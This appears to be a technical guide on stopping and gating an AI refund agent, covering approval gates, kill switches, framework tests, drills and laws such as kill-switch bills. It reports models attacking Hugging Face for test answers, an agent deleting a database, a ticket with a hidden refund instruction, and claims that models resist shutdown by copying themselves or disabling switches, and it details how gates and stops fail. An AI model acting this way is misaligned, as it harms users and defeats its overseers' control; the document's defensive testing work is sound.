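Before undoing anything, the harness needs an accurate list of what the run did. Trofimov and Novikov studied how agents recover from code that failed partway through, and found three cases in which an agent emptied a shopping cart that existed before the run. The shop can prevent similar mistakes by checking any unknown outcomes with the service concerned, then allowing cleanup code to change only the bookings and reservations in the run's log. Each compensating action also needs its own idempotency key, and large actions may need approval.

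Some effects can't be fully undone. A second email can correct a false statement, but the customer has still read the first one. If a shop charges a customer twice, refunding the extra charge doesn't reverse an overdraft fee it caused. Li counts a duplicate as a failure even if the agent later compensates for it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged."

### Which control takes precedence

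Controls can give conflicting answers. A supervisor might approve a refund just after another employee has killed the run, or after the run has reached its limit. The harness needs a fixed order for resolving these conflicts:

```
before sending an approved call:
    if a kill covers this run: void the approval; stop
    if the current policy denies the call: refuse it
    if the run is paused or over a limit:
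        record the approval, but don't send the call
    if the approval has expired, the facts have changed,
            or the run has restarted after a kill:
        ask for a new decision
    otherwise: send the call with its saved key
```

A kill takes precedence because the person who ordered it may know something the supervisor doesn't. It should void pending approvals permanently, or a restart could release a refund that everyone thought the kill had stopped. The harness can enforce this by numbering each start of a run, storing that number in every approval, and rejecting approvals from earlier starts.

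An approval doesn't override a budget, because a supervisor who agrees that a customer deserves an $800 refund hasn't necessarily agreed that the run should continue after an unusual burst of refunds. If the refund needs a higher limit, someone has to approve that separately.

Anthropic's hosted agents follow a similar rule for model spending. A session that has reached its spending cap still accepts an answer to a pending approval request but makes no new model requests. The cap limits model requests, not tool calls, so a builder should test whether an approved tool call can still run.

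Two details could mislead an operator. If one part of a session is waiting for approval and another has reached the budget, the session's status shows only that it needs an answer. If every part has paused at the budget, the platform accepts an interrupt, but it has no effect. The operator could believe the session had stopped for good, when it would actually resume once a colleague raised the budget. The shop's own stop flag would prevent its refund tool from running in that case.

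### One ticket with repeated refunds

A small hotel orders three televisions at $800 each and ten toasters at $60 each, for a total of $3,000. One television and one toaster arrive broken, so the shop owes the hotel $860.

For business orders like this one, the shop has replaced its one-refund rule with a $1,000 limit on refunds per run. The limit counts refunds waiting for approval and those with an unknown outcome. The shop's other refund totals count only refunds Stripe has confirmed.

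The shop's harness gives each approved refund a fixed idempotency key, but it mistakenly gives a refund that doesn't need approval a new key on every attempt. That afternoon, a network fault prevents Stripe's responses from reaching the harness.

| Time | What happens | Paid to the hotel | Counted towards the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The model requests both refunds at once. The harness holds the $800 refund for approval and sends the $60 one. Stripe pays it, but the response never arrives. | $60 | $860 |
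| 14:01 | The refund tool tries again with a new key, and Stripe pays again. | $120 | $920 |
| 14:02 | The same thing happens a third time. | $180 | $980 |
| 14:03 | A fourth attempt would bring the count to $1,040. The harness refuses it, pauses the run and alerts the operator. | $180 | $980 |
| 14:06 | A supervisor who hasn't seen the alert approves the $800 refund. The harness records the approval but doesn't send the refund. | $180 | $980 |
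| 14:10 | The operator checks Stripe's records and finds three $60 refunds. | $180 | $980 |
| 14:12 | The operator makes every refund wait for approval, so that each one gets a fixed key. | $180 | $980 |
| 14:15 | The operator voids the $800 approval and requests $680 instead. | $180 | $860 |
| 14:20 | The supervisor approves the new request. The first response gets lost again, but the harness retries with the same key and Stripe pays only once. | $860 | $860 |

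The operator chose to redirect the run. Reducing the television refund by $120 offset the two extra toaster refunds, so the shop didn't have to ask the hotel for money back. The harness then gave the model the four payments and their total so that the model could explain them in its email to the hotel.

Raising the limit to $2,000 at 14:10 could have led to a $1,140 overpayment. If the fault had continued, the tool could have sent 17 more toaster refunds, and the approved $800 would also have gone out, bringing the hotel's total to $2,000.

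The next table shows what happens when one control is removed and the others stay in place, assuming that the network fault continues, nobody notices the problem without an alert, and the hotel keeps any extra money.

| Control removed | What the hotel receives | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $860 | $0 |
| The $1,000 limit | 36 toaster refunds and $800, until another refund would exceed the original charge | $2,100 |
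| The approval gate | $800 and up to two toaster refunds before the limit trips | Up to $60, or $860 if the television claim was false |
| The rule that an approval can't restart a paused run | Three toaster refunds and $800 | $120 |
| The check of Stripe's records | The three toaster refunds, plus $860 from an employee who assumes they failed | $180 |

The limit makes the biggest difference here, but it took effect quickly only because the pending television refund had already used most of it. A run with just the toaster claim could have sent 16 refunds, or $900 too much, before it stopped. Other business orders could have had the same problem, so at 14:12 the operator changed the rule for every refund. If several runs had already been repeating refunds, killing the agent would have been safer, and would have immediately voided the supervisor's $800 approval.

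A fixed key on the first toaster refund would have made all this unnecessary, because the hotel would have received only $60 for the toaster no matter how many times the tool retried.

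## Testing that rejections, pauses and stops hold

A test that cut the connection to Stripe just after each refund would have exposed the hotel's problem before it cost any money. Builders can test the other controls by deliberately creating the moment when each might fail, then counting the side effects.

Khan, an independent researcher, did this for six agent frameworks in July 2026. The test programs used no AI model, so they behaved the same way every time, and they recorded exactly when each side effect passed its commit point. Khan tested four conditions:

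1. While an approval is pending, no side effect that needs approval goes ahead.
2. A rejected side effect never goes ahead.
3. After a run resumes, each side effect happens at most once.
4. Once the software has reported a cancellation or timeout, no further side effects from that run occur.

No framework met all the conditions that applied to it. The frameworks don't formally guarantee these conditions, which Khan infers from feature names and documentation. LangChain, for example, describes interrupts as a way to "pause graph execution", where the graph is the whole workflow. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch with what operators expect, and leaves it to the frameworks' maintainers to decide which are bugs.

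### One call waits while another goes ahead

Suppose the model responds to the television claim with two tool calls at once, one to issue the $800 refund and one to email the customer that the money is on its way. The gate pauses the refund, but the framework sends the email because it belongs to the same step. An hour later the supervisor rejects the refund, but the customer already has the shop's promise in writing.

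Khan found this behaviour in all five frameworks that have a gate before execution: the OpenAI Agents SDK, Microsoft Agent Framework, LlamaIndex Workflows, and the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. The sixth, CrewAI, has no such gate because it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

The parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver the supervisor's decision, so a faster supervisor wouldn't help. In one demonstration, a web request reached its destination about half a second before a scripted rejection.

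To find the boundary, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one gate and one to three side effects.

| Position of the side effect | Went ahead during the pause |
|---|---|
| On a parallel branch, in the same step as the gate | 577 of 577 |
| On a parallel branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the gate, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The gate reliably held actions that came after it, but not actions that ran alongside it in the same step. A builder should therefore put the pause inside the refund tool, directly before the refund, rather than in a separate approval step that runs in parallel.

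The email is still a problem because it assumes a decision nobody has made. Sending it didn't violate the shop's policy, which requires approval for large refunds but not for ordinary emails. The harness can prevent this by holding every call with a side effect if any call in the same response needs approval. Lookups can go ahead. This rule will delay some harmless actions, such as the hotel's $60 toaster refund, which didn't depend on the television refund.

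### Repeats, cancellations and timeouts

The frameworks differed much more on the other conditions.

| Framework | Repeated a side effect after resuming | Side effect after a reported cancellation | Side effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
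| Microsoft Agent Framework | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout late |

A framework can run ordinary code in a worker thread, a separate line of execution, so that the code doesn't block everything else. Cancelling the run makes the framework stop waiting for the thread but doesn't stop the thread, so a refund can still go out. Where Khan also tried asynchronous Python tools, which can receive a cancellation while they wait, they stopped cleanly. In JavaScript, even asynchronous code kept running. The same stop button can therefore have different effects on two tools that look the same to an operator.

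The timeout results show that some of these failures are avoidable. The OpenAI Agents SDK won't attach its time limit to a tool it can't cancel, so the builder learns of the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI reports the timeout accurately, but only after the late tool has finished, so the time limit doesn't stop the tool. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan set one in the surrounding program.

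*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports similar faults in the author's own harness. Pressing Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command immediately produced the message "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and completed its side effect in all three trials. Killing the harness's process outright did end the command, in three out of three trials. Another command, with a three-second limit, kept running after the harness reported a timeout and held up the run for 45 seconds.

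Moving to Temporal would fix only part of this. In Khan's tests, Temporal didn't repeat completed work, but a parallel action still went ahead while another waited for approval, and a task could finish after its reported timeout. A cancelled task stopped only if it regularly reported back to Temporal, which is how it receives the cancellation. Khan doesn't count this as a mismatch, because Temporal documents how its cancellations and timeouts work and doesn't suggest that one waiting branch pauses the others. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, a pre-release plugin, runs LangGraph workflows on Temporal. A builder who adopts it should repeat the parallel-call test on that setup.

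### How often real models trigger the failure

A parallel action can bypass the gate only if the model requests several actions at once. Khan ran four models through LangGraph 300 times each, on three tasks.

| Model | Runs in which an action went ahead during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

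The total of about 18% is a poor estimate of how often this happens in production. Khan wrote ten tasks to create the conditions for the failure and used three that had provoked it. The workflow put the approval on one branch and the dangerous action on another, so the action went ahead every time a model combined the calls. A pause inside the dangerous tool would have held the action. The experiment in effect measured how often models combine calls, which depends heavily on the model and the task.

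On a standard customer-service benchmark that Khan didn't write, models mostly made changes one at a time. GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 responses containing an action that would need approval, and none of those responses also contained a lookup. Nine of GPT-4o's 52 responses contained two or more such actions, and none of Claude's did.

Some tasks naturally involve two actions, though. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both actions together in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and emailing them is a similar job. An attacker can also encourage a model to combine actions. Given a ticket with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in seven and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

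Khan, the study's only author, also wrote the gate it proposes as a remedy. The search for public reports found 13 related failures, mostly repeated work and confusion between several pending approvals, but none in which someone described an action going ahead while they were deciding. People may not notice when this happens, or it may be rare. A user's trace in the forum thread *What is the situation of supersteps in a graph containing interrupted subgraph* provides some outside support for the mechanism, since it also shows a second node running in the same step as the paused one.

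### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every tool must call before it causes a side effect. A wrapper of about 20 lines around each tool sends SoundGate the run's identifier, an idempotency key and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then releases, holds or blocks the action. It blocks any action that a person has rejected, that it has already released, or that comes from a cancelled run. A worker thread that survives a cancellation can keep computing, but SoundGate blocks it from issuing a refund.

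When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none went ahead during the pause. SoundGate also released all 20 legitimate changes in a set of benchmark conversations, adding about a millisecond to each.

These results depend on complete mediation, so every tool with a side effect needs the wrapper. Khan also tested blocking the agent's network access to everything except SoundGate, so that a tool someone forgot to wrap fails with an error on first use. The network block doesn't cover a tool that writes to a shared file that another program acts on. That case needs further restrictions in the operating system.

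SoundGate also holds only the actions the builder has marked as needing approval. It would release the television email immediately, so the shop would still need its rule about holding everything in the same response.

Only the shop's own refund service holds the Stripe key, so it can do the same job for refunds if it checks the approval, the idempotency key and the stop flag itself. The shop may therefore not need a new product.

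### Whether the frameworks have changed

Khan tested version 1.2.7 of LangGraph for Python. According to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.2.20, released on 5 November 2026, gave each interrupt within a task its own identifier and added a strict mode that refuses outdated answers. This should help prevent a supervisor's approval of one refund from releasing another, if the builder turns the mode on.

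LangChain has also added a setting that creates a separate pause for each call that needs approval, instead of one for the whole batch. It recommends the setting for new agents and plans to make it the default.

Both changes affect how an answer reaches a paused call, but not what parallel calls do in the meantime. The release notes that Releasebot lists for 3 to 20 November, up to version 1.2.24, don't mention holding parallel actions. LangGraph's other stop features also have limits. According to LangChain, its time limits for individual nodes work only with asynchronous code, and its graceful shutdown takes effect after the current step has finished, so a refund in that step would still go out.

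No framework's release notes can show that a particular agent is safe. Tests like Khan's need no model or API key, so the shop can run its own after every upgrade.

### Five tests for the shop

For these tests, the shop should replace the model with a script that returns fixed responses, so that each test reliably creates the intended situation. It also needs stand-ins for Stripe and the mail server that can delay their responses and that number every request they accept. The tests should count side effects at these stand-ins, because the harness's log may show a cancellation that didn't work.

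| Test | What to do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reject during parallel calls | In one response, request an $800 refund, a $900 refund and an email announcing both. After a minute, approve the first refund and reject the second. | Nothing goes out before the decisions. Afterwards, only the $800 refund does, and the email doesn't go out as written. |
| Restart after approval | Approve a refund, then crash the harness before it sends the request. Repeat with a crash after Stripe pays but before the answer arrives, and with one after the harness saves the answer. | Stripe never pays twice, and every case ends in one payment or an alert to an employee. |
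| Kill during a slow call | Start a tool that works for 30 seconds and then requests a refund. Kill the run after five seconds. | No refund follows the report that the run has stopped, and no process from the run is still alive. |
| Exceed a budget in parallel | Give a run a $10 cap. From two processes at once, request 20 calls that can cost $2 each. | No more than five calls run at once, and the total never passes $10. |
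| Time the stop | Stop the agent while it has calls, child agents and queued emails in progress. | The last side effect comes within a limit the shop set beforehand, such as ten seconds. |

A reply in Anthony's forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* confirms that LangGraph has no supported way for code to detect that it is running again after an approval. An internal flag exists, but it also turns on during ordinary retries. The builder therefore has to rely on idempotency keys or on separating the steps, and the restart test shows whether that worked.

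The kill test needs a second version in which Stripe has already accepted the refund request but hasn't responded. No switch can prevent that refund. To pass, the harness should show the run as "stopping" until it has determined the refund's outcome, and only then as "stopped". If it can't determine the outcome, it should report it as unknown.

A stop can also work at some moments and fail at others. Joshi recommends testing it before a request goes to the model, halfway through the response, while an approval is open, while a tool is running and during the wait before a retry. The shop should also click "approve" on an old request after the kill. Another test is to make the stop flag unreadable and check that the agent pauses within a minute. Hemingway's sample switch would fail that test because it treats a missing flag as permission to continue.

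Hemingway also provides a useful agent for testing budgets. It never finishes, and its only tool has a simulated cost. The shop can use a similar agent to confirm that a cap ends an endless run, without paying for one. The shop should also restart the harness halfway through the test to check that this doesn't reset the count to zero.

To confirm that each test can fail, the shop should switch off each control in a test copy and check that the matching test reports a failure. Khan planted five faults in SoundGate, and one set of tests caught four. The fifth appeared only when a decision and a cancellation arrived at almost the same time, so catching it took a separate test of different timings. The tests must also run the agent the way production does. Joshi's harness could run in two ways, but the routine tests covered only one, so 32 stored test results for the other were failing unnoticed.

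### Measuring how long a stop takes

Time to stop should run from the stop command to the last side effect, as recorded by the service that carried it out. A dashboard can show "stopped" much earlier, by about 26 seconds in Joshi's Ctrl-C test.

The test has to run until any email that the switch failed to hold would have been sent. The shop delays outgoing emails by ten minutes, so a one-minute test would be too short. Follow-up emails due the next morning would take even longer to appear, but the test can use a simulated clock and move it forward to the next day instead of waiting overnight.

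The shop should report the slowest stop as well as the typical one. Suppose 19 stops take two seconds and one takes 40 seconds because a script was still running. The average is only 3.9 seconds, but if a thief is requesting a $40 refund every second, the slow stop costs $1,600.

If the slowest stops are too slow, the shop can look for the cause by recording when the harness received the command, when it blocked new calls, when the last process ended and when the last side effect occurred. A long gap before the last process ends points to a tool that ignores cancellation. A side effect after every process has ended points to queued work or to a request that another company had already accepted.

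### What a run of successes proves

Some failures depend on timing and appear only occasionally. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten runs, and Joshi never found the cause. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that a control is reliable, because a control that fails one time in 50 would usually pass.

If a control fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability that it works in all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the shop sees no failures in n trials, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

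| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If supervisors reject two refunds a day, they reject 730 a year. After 300 successful tests of rejection, up to about seven of those refunds could still go out each year. After 3,000 successful tests, the figure falls below one. Scripted tests cost almost nothing, so the shop can easily run 3,000.

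The trials have to be independent. Running the same script 3,000 times on software that behaves the same way each time gives no more evidence than running it once. Each trial should vary the conditions that could affect the result, such as the order of the calls, Stripe's response time and the exact moment of the kill.

The result also applies only to the kinds of situation tested. Khan compared SoundGate's code with a formal model of its rules over 12 million random operations, found no differences, and put the rate of differences below about one in four million for operations like those. That figure doesn't cover a tool that someone forgot to wrap. The count restarts from zero with each new version of the framework or harness, and after any fix for a failure.

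### Drills

Software tests can't show whether the right person will use the switch. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes failures in which the person best placed to act lacks the necessary permissions, and the system lacks a stop button that everyone can use, like the red one on an escalator. In another kind of failure, a stop is available and the rules require it, but nobody uses it, as when a pilot continues an unstable landing approach instead of going around.

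A drill can show how long staff take to notice a problem and stop the agent. Suppose an engineer feeds a test copy of a refund agent forged claims that all use the same photograph of a kettle. The customer-service shift doesn't know when the drill will happen, and someone on it has to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent and do so with their own phone and login. If they take 14 minutes to notice, five to decide and one to stop it, a real agent paying one $40 claim a minute would have lost $800, including $560 before anyone noticed.

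The drill should start before anyone is asked to press the button, because noticing the problem is the step most likely to go wrong. Hemingway recounts that four research agents ran for eleven days and cost $47,000 while two of them passed messages back and forth. Every health check showed green, and nobody noticed the problem until someone opened the invoice.

If employees notice the fraud but hesitate to act, the shop should find out why. They may fear blame for a false alarm, or may not know that a one-hour stop costs only about $104. Telling them the cost, and thanking anyone who stops the agent unnecessarily, may help more than another written rule.

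Some drills have to use the production system, because a test copy has its own credentials and so can't be used to check whether the employee on call can revoke the real ones. Stopping the real agent for ten minutes at an average time of day delays about seven tickets. The shop could run this drill once a month with a different employee each time, and again whenever the permissions or the on-call staff change. Every few months it could make the drill harder by taking the stop-flag service offline or leaving out the engineer who usually handles incidents.

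Each drill should continue through the restart. Employees need practice checking Stripe's records, sorting the held emails and clearing old approvals, and the shop needs to know how long that takes. If restarting takes three hours, about 125 tickets will be waiting, and a supervisor who knows this may hesitate to press the switch next time.

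## What laws and standards require

The rules for electronic trading are probably the closest legal precedent for controlling AI agents, because they require both checks on individual orders and a way to cancel orders in bulk. In the EU, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must also test its shutdown arrangements every year.

### Checks on each order and a switch for all of them

Article 15 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms to check orders before they reach the market. It has applied since January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Pre-trade controls on order entry*. The regulation's chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* lists four controls, each with a rough equivalent for the refund agent.

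| Trading control | What it blocks | Equivalent for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside a set price range | Refunds above the price of the order |
| Maximum order value | A single order worth an unusually large amount | A cap on any one refund |
| Maximum order volume | A single order of unusual size | An email to too many recipients |
| Message limit | Too many messages to the trading venue | A limit on refund requests per minute |

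Software applies all of these controls without human approval. Article 15 also requires human action in two cases. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. And if a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, risk-management staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. This procedure resembles an approval gate, but the regulation reserves it for exceptional cases.

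Article 12 requires a firm to have "kill functionality", which means it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to. To cancel only some of them, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, much as the shop needs a run identifier on every queued email. The switch doesn't affect executed orders because they are past their commit point. Article 14, in the same chapter (*Resilience of Trading Systems*), also requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, which is close to a category 1 stop.

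EU rules for trading venues, which Better Regulation reproduces, also require a venue to be able to suspend a member firm's access, either on its own initiative or at the request of the member or a regulator. This outside switch still works if the firm's own systems have failed.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 focuses on preventing bad orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that a broker with direct market access needs controls designed to block orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. It also needs controls against orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

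### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was subject to that rule on 1 August 2012, when its order router, SMARS, malfunctioned. SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. Knight had just installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, so orders carrying that flag started the old function. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved that counter in 2005 and never retested the function, which no longer stopped once it had filled the order.

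SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of other stock. It lost over $460 million.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this:

- Starting at 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
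- The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but no software blocked orders when the account exceeded it.
- Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. One attempted fix removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg as well.

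Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the rule.

### What carries over to agents

Knight's $2 million limit failed because, like a spending alert, it couldn't block the next order. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control immediately before SMARS sent orders to the market, even though several systems earlier in the order path had controls.

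The SEC also noted that Knight didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This check is easy to run and would work well for agents. In the hotel's case, it would have found two toaster refunds for one broken toaster, even if nobody knew about the missing idempotency key.

Knight's engineers made their problem worse by trying to repair the system while it was still trading. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The shop could write a similar rule telling supervisors to turn off refunds before looking for the cause if refunds outnumber refund claims.

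Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Software can check a trading order against numerical limits and a market price, but the shop can't use either to tell whether a photograph of a broken television is genuine. The trading rules are therefore a good precedent for budgets and deny rules, but not for making a person approve every action.

Knight could also trade its way out of its unwanted positions, at a loss of about 7% of their value. Trading can't undo a deleted database or an email sent to the wrong person. This is a reason to control an agent's irreversible actions more strictly than the trading rules control orders.

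### An emergency stop doesn't replace a guard

The European Commission states in the regulation's introduction that different types of risk need different controls, including checks before an order, alerts during trading and further checks afterwards. Similarly, under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, designers may use an emergency stop to supplement a machine's other safeguards but not to replace them. On a metal press, for example, the stop button can only limit the injury once the operator's hand is inside, so the press still needs a guard to keep the hand out.

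ISO 13850 doesn't cover software agents, but dropping an approval gate because the kill switch is fast would be the same mistake. The standard also requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override the machine's other functions. The shop's harness follows that rule when it lets the kill switch void an approval.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems, covers both stopping a system and overruling a single result. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 26, the deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

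Among other things, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Neither ability amounts to a general duty to approve each action in advance. But an agent's output may be a tool call that commits within a second, and a person can't override a rejection letter that has already gone out. A provider could reasonably conclude that a person can override such calls only if the harness holds them before they commit. That is an interpretation of Article 14, and the text leaves the provider room to choose another method.

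The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, like a face scan that unlocks a phone.

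The EU AI Act classifies an agent as high-risk based on its intended use, not on how independently it acts. The listed high-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness and deciding on access to public benefits. The Act also covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A listed system can be exempt if it only performs a narrow procedural task or something similarly minor, unless it profiles people.

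Neither the refund agent nor a coding agent like the one at PocketOS is on the list, even though one can move money and the other can delete a company's database. If the shop let its agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, that part of its work could well count as high-risk, because the agent would be judging their creditworthiness.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Builders should check the current consolidated text for the dates in force.

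### Who could order a stop in the United States

The US proposals of 2026 mainly cover companies that develop large models, so they would stop a model or cut off its users rather than halt one agent's run. Many followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*.

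Days later, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). It would cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if developing the system took more than $100 million in computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off all its users, and suspend a particular account or pattern of use.

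The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that one of the following had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
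- a loss of control, in which the system pursued a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

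The loss-of-control trigger is broad because it has no minimum amount of damage. One example in the U.S. House of Representatives text is a system that disobeys its operator in a "high-stakes context". The PocketOS deletion might qualify on a literal reading, although shutting down a whole model in response would be disproportionate. The exclusion for testing is unclear. The Hugging Face attack began as part of a test, but it left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, so it would probably count as a loss of control.

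Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave experts two months to recommend changes to California law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). They were to consider a kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced ones, with an independent organisation regularly verifying that it works. The order didn't require a switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). It revived an idea Newsom had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

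California's AI safety recommendations followed on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are still proposals. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office.

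Feldgoise and colleagues list two other bills in Congress, Senate bill S.5417 and a House bill by Tom Kean Jr., among the proposals to require kill switches. They note that some of these proposals would let officials order the use of kill switches. Kean, a Republican, introduced his AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, arguing that people must remain in control of complex AI systems. Mark (2026) reports in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* that senators blocked an attempt by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to speed up a kill-switch bill.

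The Stop Rogue AI Act may matter more than any of these to someone building an ordinary agent. McEachran describes it as a bipartisan bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and best practices for controlling AI agents.

### Arguments for and against a government switch

Supporters argue that the government's powers should be settled before an emergency. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, Lieu calls for "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of the state's advisers, says that whether a model can be reliably shut down is one of the hardest questions in AI safety governance. Independent verification would at least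 provide evidence about it.

Semafor objects that capable models may resist a shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that models have already tried all three. A switch outside the model partly addresses this objection. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can turn those servers off without the model's cooperation. It can't do that for a copy on someone else's machines, or for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone may download. If the shop ran a downloaded model on its own servers, an order to the developer wouldn't stop the refund agent.

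Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different incidents need different kill switches. Blocking an internet address or an account may be enough against a criminal misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader interventions and more coordination between the organisations that control them. Lieu's bill partly reflects this by asking the Secretary to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. But its emergency orders go to the AI company the bill covers, and an escaped agent may be running on someone else's computers.

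Another criticism concerns the decision to use the switch. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks of November proposals from California and Congress what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Lieu's earlier bill covers the first two questions reasonably well. On testing, it requires an audit after a company has carried out an order, so the audit could find a faulty switch only after it was needed. An auditor could instead ask for the results of stop tests before any order is given.

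### Which rules require which control

| Rule | Status | Stopping the system | Checking single actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | In force for algorithmic trading | Required | Automatic checks required; a person must authorise exceptions |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | In force for brokers with market access | The SEC expected Knight to have guidance on disconnecting | Automatic checks required |
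| ISO 13850 | International standard for machinery | Sets requirements for the emergency stop | Outside its scope |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted; high-risk systems only | Required | A person must be able to override outputs; two must confirm remote biometric matches |
| Lieu's bill | Not enacted | Would require it for large AI companies | Not required |
| California's recommendations | Not law | Would require shutdown protocols | No approval of single actions proposed |

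Few of these rules require human approval before an action, and those that do require it only for a narrow class of cases. Even the trading rules let firms choose most of their own limits. None of the rules in the table specifies which of the shop's refunds need a supervisor's approval.

The US proposals could still affect the shop through its model provider. Under Lieu's bill, the narrowest stop available to the government would be to suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use, and the shop's agents might all share one account. The provider would have to notify users as far as practicable, but not necessarily before cutting them off. TechTarget advises companies to consider these controls in vendor contracts before any law requires them. The shop could ask its provider to suspend only one agent's key where that would be enough, to name a contact who can reverse a mistaken suspension,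 and to give as much notice of a shutdown as the law allows.
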